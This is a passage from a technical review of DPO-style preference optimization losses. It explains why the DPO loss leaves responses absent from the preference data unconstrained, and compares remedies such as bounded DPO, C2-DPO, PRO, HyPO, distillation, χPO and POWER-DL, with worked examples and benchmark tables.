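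Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted growth in reward explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Together with the 2023 study of RLHF, this means that a win rate that rises and then levels off or falls is not specific to DPO, so this pattern alone can't establish that the missing constraint in DPO's loss is responsible.

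**Training on fixed pairs.** Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute over-optimization to weak regularization. Near the start of training, a DPO-style loss is approximately a term that rewards a larger gap ρ plus a term proportional to the average of ρ². If both responses in every pair come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term matches that of the reverse KL penalty, up to a constant. If the pairs come from the reference policy, the two gradients stop matching as the trained policy moves away from the reference.

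They split the gradient for fixed pairs into two parts, one of which, they note, lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. The other part cancels this effect exactly when all the log-ratios move together, because ρ then stays the same. The squared term therefore allows the likelihoods to fall together but doesn't cause them to, which is the same gap in the loss found earlier through algebra.

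Nguyen and colleagues also cite a finding that seems to count against coverage as the cause. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues found that methods trained on fixed data declined more than methods that sample new responses during training, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference. However, even a fixed dataset with much better coverage leaves out nearly all long responses. Sampling during training, by contrast, lets raters or a reward model mark down a bad response once the policy starts to produce it.

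A better-controlled test would keep the labels, the reference policy and the number of training steps the same, and change only whether the comparisons include responses that the policy has begun to favour. If including them removed the decline, unconstrained rewards would be the most likely cause. Iterative DPO on SafeRLHF comes closest, but it changed too many other things. Existing measurements show that implicit rewards can be badly wrong on the responses a trained model writes, but not how much of that error comes from the missing constraint rather than from flawed labels, excessive training or the way the network generalizes.

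## Which changes to the loss remove the freedom, and at what cost?

A DPO-style loss depends only on the gaps in log-ratio within pairs. To constrain absent responses, a developer has to add a term whose value can change while those gaps stay the same. The proposed remedies differ in how much probability they give absent responses, as the four-response example shows. In that example, the DPO loss at β = 1 fixes the ratio of A to B at 4 to 1 and leaves two dimensions free, because raters never compared C or D.

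### Holding up the compared responses

The simplest remedy is to add the supervised term −κ log π(y_w|x) to the DPO loss, a combination that *Rethinking DPO* calls DPO+NLL. With any κ above zero, moving probability from absent responses to preferred ones lowers the loss, so the loss no longer stays the same when the probabilities of both compared responses fall by the same factor.

Hejna and colleagues proposed a bias term for contrastive preference learning, their method for robot control. It multiplies the rejected response's log-probability by a number λ between 0 and 1:

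−log σ(β[log π(y_w) − λ log π(y_l)]).

If both log-probabilities rise by c, the bracketed expression rises by (1 − λ)c and the loss falls. Hejna and colleagues prove that the term breaks ties in favour of policies that make the compared behaviour more likely.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes bounded DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l)] − β log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]), where π_mix = λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref.

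The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), so after a certain point the policy can reduce the loss only by raising the preferred response's probability. Policies A and B in the opening one-pair example had equal DPO loss. With λ = 0.5, bounded DPO gives A a loss of 0.478, but it gives B, which favours absent responses, a loss of 0.963, which is higher than the reference policy's 0.693.

C2-DPO instead constrains the two compared responses jointly. Asadi and colleagues require φ(π(y_w)) + φ(π(y_l)) to keep its reference value, where φ is any increasing function. If one probability rises, the other then has to fall. They turn the constraint into a penalty, and with φ = log the loss becomes

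L_DPO + λ(log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] + log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])².

We can calculate where each of these losses is lowest for a tabular policy in the four-response example:

| Loss | A | B | C and D combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Four times B | Any | Any |
| Supervised term, κ = 1 | 0.777 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Bias term, λ = 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.751 | 0.249 | 0 |
| C2-DPO, φ = log | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0.134, divided in any way |
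| C2-DPO, φ(π) = π | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.300, divided in any way |

The supervised term, the bias term and bounded DPO all make the solution unique by removing every absent response. That helps if C and D are gibberish, but it also removes an excellent answer that no rater compared. C2-DPO removes only one of the two free dimensions. It limits the combined probability of C and D, but D could still have nearly all of it.

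### What these terms cost in practice

DPO+NLL raises log π(y_w) with gradient weight βσ(−z) + κ, where z is the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses and κ is the coefficient on the supervised term. At the common settings β = 0.1 and κ = 1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start of training and less as the gap grows, while the supervised term always contributes 1. *Rethinking DPO* finds that a small κ does not fix DPO's problem and a large one moves the policy far from the reference.

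The bias term would have a similar effect on long texts. Suppose both responses have a log-probability of −100, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The input to σ is then −5, so the gradient has over 99% of its maximum weight. The weight would stay nearly that high even if the policy already strongly favoured the right response, because the loss also requires both texts to become much more likely. Hejna and colleagues tested the term on simulated robot tasks, and on one task their method worked well at every λ they tried. These results don't show how the term would affect a language model.

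Bounded DPO guarantees that the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability if every training step lowers the loss. The loss then never rises above its starting value, so π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l) never falls below π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). The bound follows because π_mix(y_l) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l). The theory covers only one pair per prompt, and with λ = 0.5 the guarantee still allows the preferred response to lose half its probability.

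*Rethinking DPO* compared these methods on Qwen2.5 models in 2025. DPOP subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the trained model gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
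| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO has the highest score in every column, but each score comes from one training run. With IFEval's 541 prompts, a score near 27% has a standard error of about two points. The consistent lead is encouraging, though no single difference is large. In a toy test with two compared and two absent responses per prompt, bounded DPO and the supervised term suppressed the absent responses, while DPO and DPOP failed to suppress some of them.

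In C2-DPO, the choice of φ affects how much probability the preferred response can gain. If the plain sum of the two probabilities has to stay constant, the preferred response can gain at most the rejected response's reference probability, which might be 10⁻⁴⁵ for a response of 200 tokens. The logarithmic version has no such limit, and it also did better in head-to-head comparisons with DPO on Zephyr-7B-SFT in early 2025, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Asadi and colleagues report that it beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model too.

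They also found that raising the preferred response's probability didn't always give the best model, and that the best performance usually came from making some absent responses more likely. This counts against the aim of this group of remedies, because a loss that drives the probability of every absent response toward zero works against such increases. Only the network's tendency to generalize keeps those probabilities from reaching zero.

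### PRO and the common ratio

PRO (proximalized preference optimization) tries to constrain absent responses without removing them. Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2025, starting from a way to split the DPO loss in two. Let z be the gap in implicit reward between y₁ and y₂, and let p be the probability that raters prefer y₁. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the expected loss on the pair,

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z),

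equals

−(p − ½)z − ½[log σ(z) + log σ(−z)].

The first term, the optimizer, contains all the label information. Averaged over pairs, it becomes proportional to −β E[s(y) log π(y)], where s(y) is the response's average win rate minus ½. Minimizing it raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest.

The second term, the regularizer, does not depend on the preference labels. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and the preference probability that the policy implies. It is lowest at z = 0, where the policy and the reference policy give the same odds between the two responses.

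Ordinary DPO calculates both terms on the compared pairs, so the regularizer also depends only on the gaps within those pairs. But nobody has to label a pair for the regularizer to use it. Guo and colleagues therefore apply it to pairs drawn from a distribution μ that gives every possible response a positive probability, and multiply it by a coefficient α. They prove that the best policy, if one exists, satisfies

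α E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) − ½] = [μ̂(y)/μ(y)] · ŝ(y), with y′ drawn from μ,

for every response y. Here r̂ is the implicit reward, μ̂(y) is the response's share of the labeled data, and ŝ(y) is its observed win rate minus ½.

For an absent response, μ̂(y) is zero, so the right side is zero. The left side rises steadily with r̂(y), so only one value of r̂(y) can make it zero, and that value is the same for every absent response. This gives their Corollary 3.3:

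- π(y)/π_ref(y) equals one constant C for every absent response and for every response with an even record.
- The ratio is above C for a response that wins more than half the time.
- The ratio is below C for a response that loses more than half the time.

In the four-response example, the absent responses C and D must therefore keep their reference ratio of 2 to 1. To get exact numbers we need to choose μ. The version for pairwise data gives a share η of μ to the compared responses, in proportion to how often they appear, and the rest to the absent ones. With α = 1/η² and β = 1, the solutions are:

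| η | A | B | C | D | Common ratio for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.222 | 0.191 | 0.095 | 0.954 |
| 0.9 | 0.572 | 0.164 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 0.883 |

No dimension is free any more, and the policy that produced D 80% of the time is no longer a solution. The drawback is that the policy responds less strongly to the labels. The ratio of A to B is 2.2 at η = 0.5 and 3.5 at η = 0.9, compared with 4 under DPO. The common ratio also applies equally to C and D, whatever their quality.

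### When does PRO have a solution?

As a response's probability approaches zero, the optimizer term can fall without limit while the regularizer rises without limit. If the fall outweighs the rise, the loss has no minimum. Guo and colleagues prove that a solution always exists when α is large enough, and that α ≥ 1/η² is sufficient for pairwise data.

When α is exactly 1/η², PRO amounts to DPO with extra labels that declare a tie between every compared response and every absent one. The ties connect all the responses in the comparison graph and count as wins in both directions, which meets the condition for a unique finite solution even when raters always agree. With one label, β = 1 and η = 0.5, the preferred response's implicit reward settles 0.53 above that of the absent responses and the rejected response's settles 0.53 below, whereas DPO would push the preferred and rejected responses'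 rewards apart forever.

Adding a tie for each of 10⁹⁴ texts is impossible, so Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, pools all the absent responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the compared responses, so PRO needs no extra samples and takes hardly more compute than DPO.

Pooling preserves the exact solution for A and B and for the total probability of C and D, but not the common ratio. At η = 0.5, the policy can divide the combined probability of 0.286 between C and D in any way. For a prompt with a single pair, PRO as developers would run it removes one more dimension of freedom than DPO does and leaves the rest.

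Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because the fixed total limits how much probability any absent response can gain, and nearly all absent responses start with extremely low probabilities. This limit is weak for long texts because the pool of absent responses starts with almost all the probability and keeps it. One string of gibberish could become very likely while other absent texts became less likely, leaving the pool's total unchanged.

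PRO does control the implicit rewards of the compared responses. The pool's probability is close to one both before and after training, so its implicit reward is close to zero, and the tie labels pull the implicit reward of each compared response toward zero. This prevents likelihood displacement from continuing indefinitely. It may also protect the many unseen texts that share the network's parameters with the compared responses, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

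The results suggest that this helps. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and took the best result for each method across several values of β:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
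|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| PRO with pairs | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

The largest gain is on IFEval. On ARC, a set of science questions, the two methods are about equal.

PRO needs only a score for each response, so it can also learn from responses individually labeled "desired" or "undesired". In one test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses. With β at the value that had worked on the full data, the win rate was 5.6% and the model wrote many repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset. So a model trained with PRO can still produce gibberish when the regularizer is too weak, and a developer has to find the right α by testing.

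### Sampling from the policy

To treat one absent response differently from another, training has to look at some of them. HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which *The Importance of Online Data* introduced in 2024, does this by adding back the KL penalty that disappeared from DPO:

L_DPO + λ KL(π‖π_ref).

Each training step calculates the DPO loss on a batch of pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy, which need no labels, and lowers each one's log-probability in proportion to its log-ratio. If the policy has begun to favour a response absent from the preference data, that response will appear among the samples and the penalty will lower its probability.

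In the four-response example with λ = 0.1, the unique solution is (0.535, 0.142, 0.215, 0.108). C and D again have the same ratio, now 1.08, but this time the penalty acts on each of them individually.

The penalty also limits errors from rare labels. In the earlier example where the best response lost its only comparison, suppose the other 999 pairs compare the two worse responses and split evenly. With β = 1 and λ = 0.1, an exact KL penalty keeps the best response at about 57%, close to its reference probability of 58%, because one label in a thousand contributes very little to the average loss.

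The same mechanism also keeps a poor response likely if the reference policy already favours it. In the uniform-start example, the poor response begins with a third of the probability and wins its only comparison by luck, and HyPO with these settings leaves it with about 36%.

*The Importance of Online Data* trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with both methods, using three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

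| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The win rates improved by four to six points, but the divergences are still large, so at these settings the penalty mostly slows the drift rather than preventing it. HyPO also kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model closer to the reference policy over five passes through the data.

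With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Both methods trained only the last four layers because computing power was limited.

HyPO's main drawback is that it has to sample text from the model during training. Guo and colleagues estimate that sampling text from a language model is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on that text, and they avoided sampling in PRO for this reason. HyPO still needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO trains. Its win rates on the summaries remained below those reported for PPO.

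### Borrowing scores from a reward model

Reward-model distillation gets its extra information from an explicit reward model r. For any two responses, Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the difference in their scores:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] + β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])².

A reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, so a developer can use it to connect absent responses to the rest of the comparison graph. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the training pairs cover every pair of possible responses, the best policy is the one RLHF would choose for r. The developer can calculate all the scores in advance, which takes much less compute than generating text throughout training.

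Distillation can fix two different problems, depending on which responses the developer scores. Scoring the existing preference pairs, as Fisch and colleagues suggest, replaces DPO's unlimited target for a unanimous pair with a finite one, much as IPO does, but leaves every component free to gain or lose probability. Distillation removes that freedom only if the developer scores new responses. Those scores can be wrong, and an inflated score for D would train the policy to produce it.

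The pessimistic version allows for errors in the reward model by using a set of plausible reward models. It scores each policy by its improvement over the reference policy under the model least favourable to that policy, and the policy with the highest score is chosen. If the set is too small, it may not contain a good model, and if it is too large, almost any change looks bad under some model, so the policy stays close to the reference. Fisch and colleagues show that adding the forward KL, γ KL(π_ref‖π), to the distillation loss approximates this objective.

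They also add the same term directly to DPO, which gives pessimistic DPO. The forward KL averages over responses from the reference policy, so a developer can generate the samples once, before training. In the four-response example with γ = 0.1, the solution is (0.551, 0.149, 0.200, 0.100). C and D keep their reference probabilities exactly, and for a tabular policy this holds for any γ above zero.

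This makes the forward KL good at preserving responses that the reference policy already writes, but much less effective at keeping a rare bad response rare. Raising one response from one in a million to 10%, while scaling down the others, adds about 0.11 nats of forward KL and 1.1 nats of reverse KL. If the response started at 10⁻³⁰, the forward KL would still be 0.11 nats, because it depends almost entirely on how much probability the other responses lose.

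To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models on 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They varied the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%, so that length could mislead the policy. One method used five reward models trained on data with different length biases. Distillation, especially the pessimistic version, did much better than DPO and IPO on biased data and about as well on unbiased data. The test supports distillation as a defence against misleading labels, but it doesn't show how the policies distributed probability among responses absent from the data.

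### Reducing errors from scarce labels

A unique solution can still be wrong if it follows a label that came out wrong by chance. χPO, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this by making large departures from the reference policy count for more. Its loss replaces each log-ratio log ρ_y, where ρ_y = π(y)/π_ref(y), with

ρ_y + log ρ_y,

and clips the resulting difference within each pair. The extra ρ_y comes from the chi-squared penalty. When a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, its log-ratio rises by only 6.9, but this quantity rises by about 1,006.

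The new loss does change when both probabilities are scaled by the same factor, but each pair still supplies only one equation for two unknowns. In the four-response example with β = 1, χPO gives the same minimum loss to (0.491, 0.209, 0.200, 0.100) and to (0.078, 0.022, 0.100, 0.800). The second policy stands out because D's implicit reward is 11.5 above A's under χPO, compared with only 3.7 under DPO. A limit on the implicit rewards of all responses would easily exclude this policy, but the clipping applies only to compared pairs.

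Huang and colleagues found that χPO held up much better than DPO in summarization runs where DPO deteriorated with a small β and repeated passes. However, χPO learns good but rare responses slowly, and its guarantee holds only for pairs sampled from the reference policy.

POWER-DL, the method that Rashidinejad and Tian propose, has two parts, one for each type of error. POWER, the part that targets overvalued poor responses, replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), where w(y) can be one divided by the response's length. The policy that maximizes reward plus β times this entropy has

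r(y) = βw(y)[1 + log π(y)] + constant.

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model and adding pessimism gives the loss

−log σ(β[w(y_w) log π(y_w) − w(y_l) log π(y_l) + w(y_w) − w(y_l)]) − ηβ w(y_w) log π(y_w).

The last term, a weighted supervised term, implements the pessimism, but it also lowers good responses that rarely appear as the preferred one.

The dynamic labels (the "DL" in the name) counter this side effect. During training, each label moves from the rater's verdict toward the policy's prediction. Once the label matches the prediction, the pair stops changing the policy. If a pair has many comparisons, the policy learns the raters' verdict before the labels have moved far, but if it has only one, the label reaches the policy's prediction before the policy learns the verdict.

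In a simplified version, each comparison moves the gap in implicit reward at a rate of 0.1 times the difference between label and prediction, and each label moves toward the prediction at a rate equal to that difference. If the predicted win rate starts at 50%, a pair with one comparison ends at 51%, and a pair with 1,000 comparisons, of which one response won 73%, ends at 72%.

This protects a good initial policy from an unlucky label, but it also makes training ignore a single correct label. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the method depends on the network to combine evidence from similar pairs. Rashidinejad and Tian reported in 2024 that, across their settings, POWER-DL improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another test of responses to user requests. Those figures measure the whole method, so they don't show how much of the gain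 came from correcting either type of error.

The table compares the remedies on absent responses and on the two errors that a rare, wrong label can cause.

| Remedy | Absent responses | Overvalued poor response | Undervalued good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term, bias term, bounded DPO | Pushes them all toward zero | Helps if better responses win many other comparisons | Makes the error worse |
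| C2-DPO | Limits their total probability | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| PRO | Fixes their total; keeps their relative probabilities only without pooling | Limits the gain | Limits the fall |
| HyPO | Keeps them near the reference policy, with weak control of very rare ones | Keeps it near its reference probability | Keeps it near its reference probability |
| Pessimistic DPO | Preserves common ones; barely restrains rare ones | Keeps it near its reference probability | Keeps it near its reference probability |
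| Reward-model distillation | Constrains only those it scores | Depends on the reward model | Depends on the reward model |
| χPO | Constrains them only with a limit on all implicit rewards | Helps if the pairs come from the reference policy | No specific protection |
| POWER-DL | Lowers them through its supervised term | Helps | Helps if the initial model is reliable |
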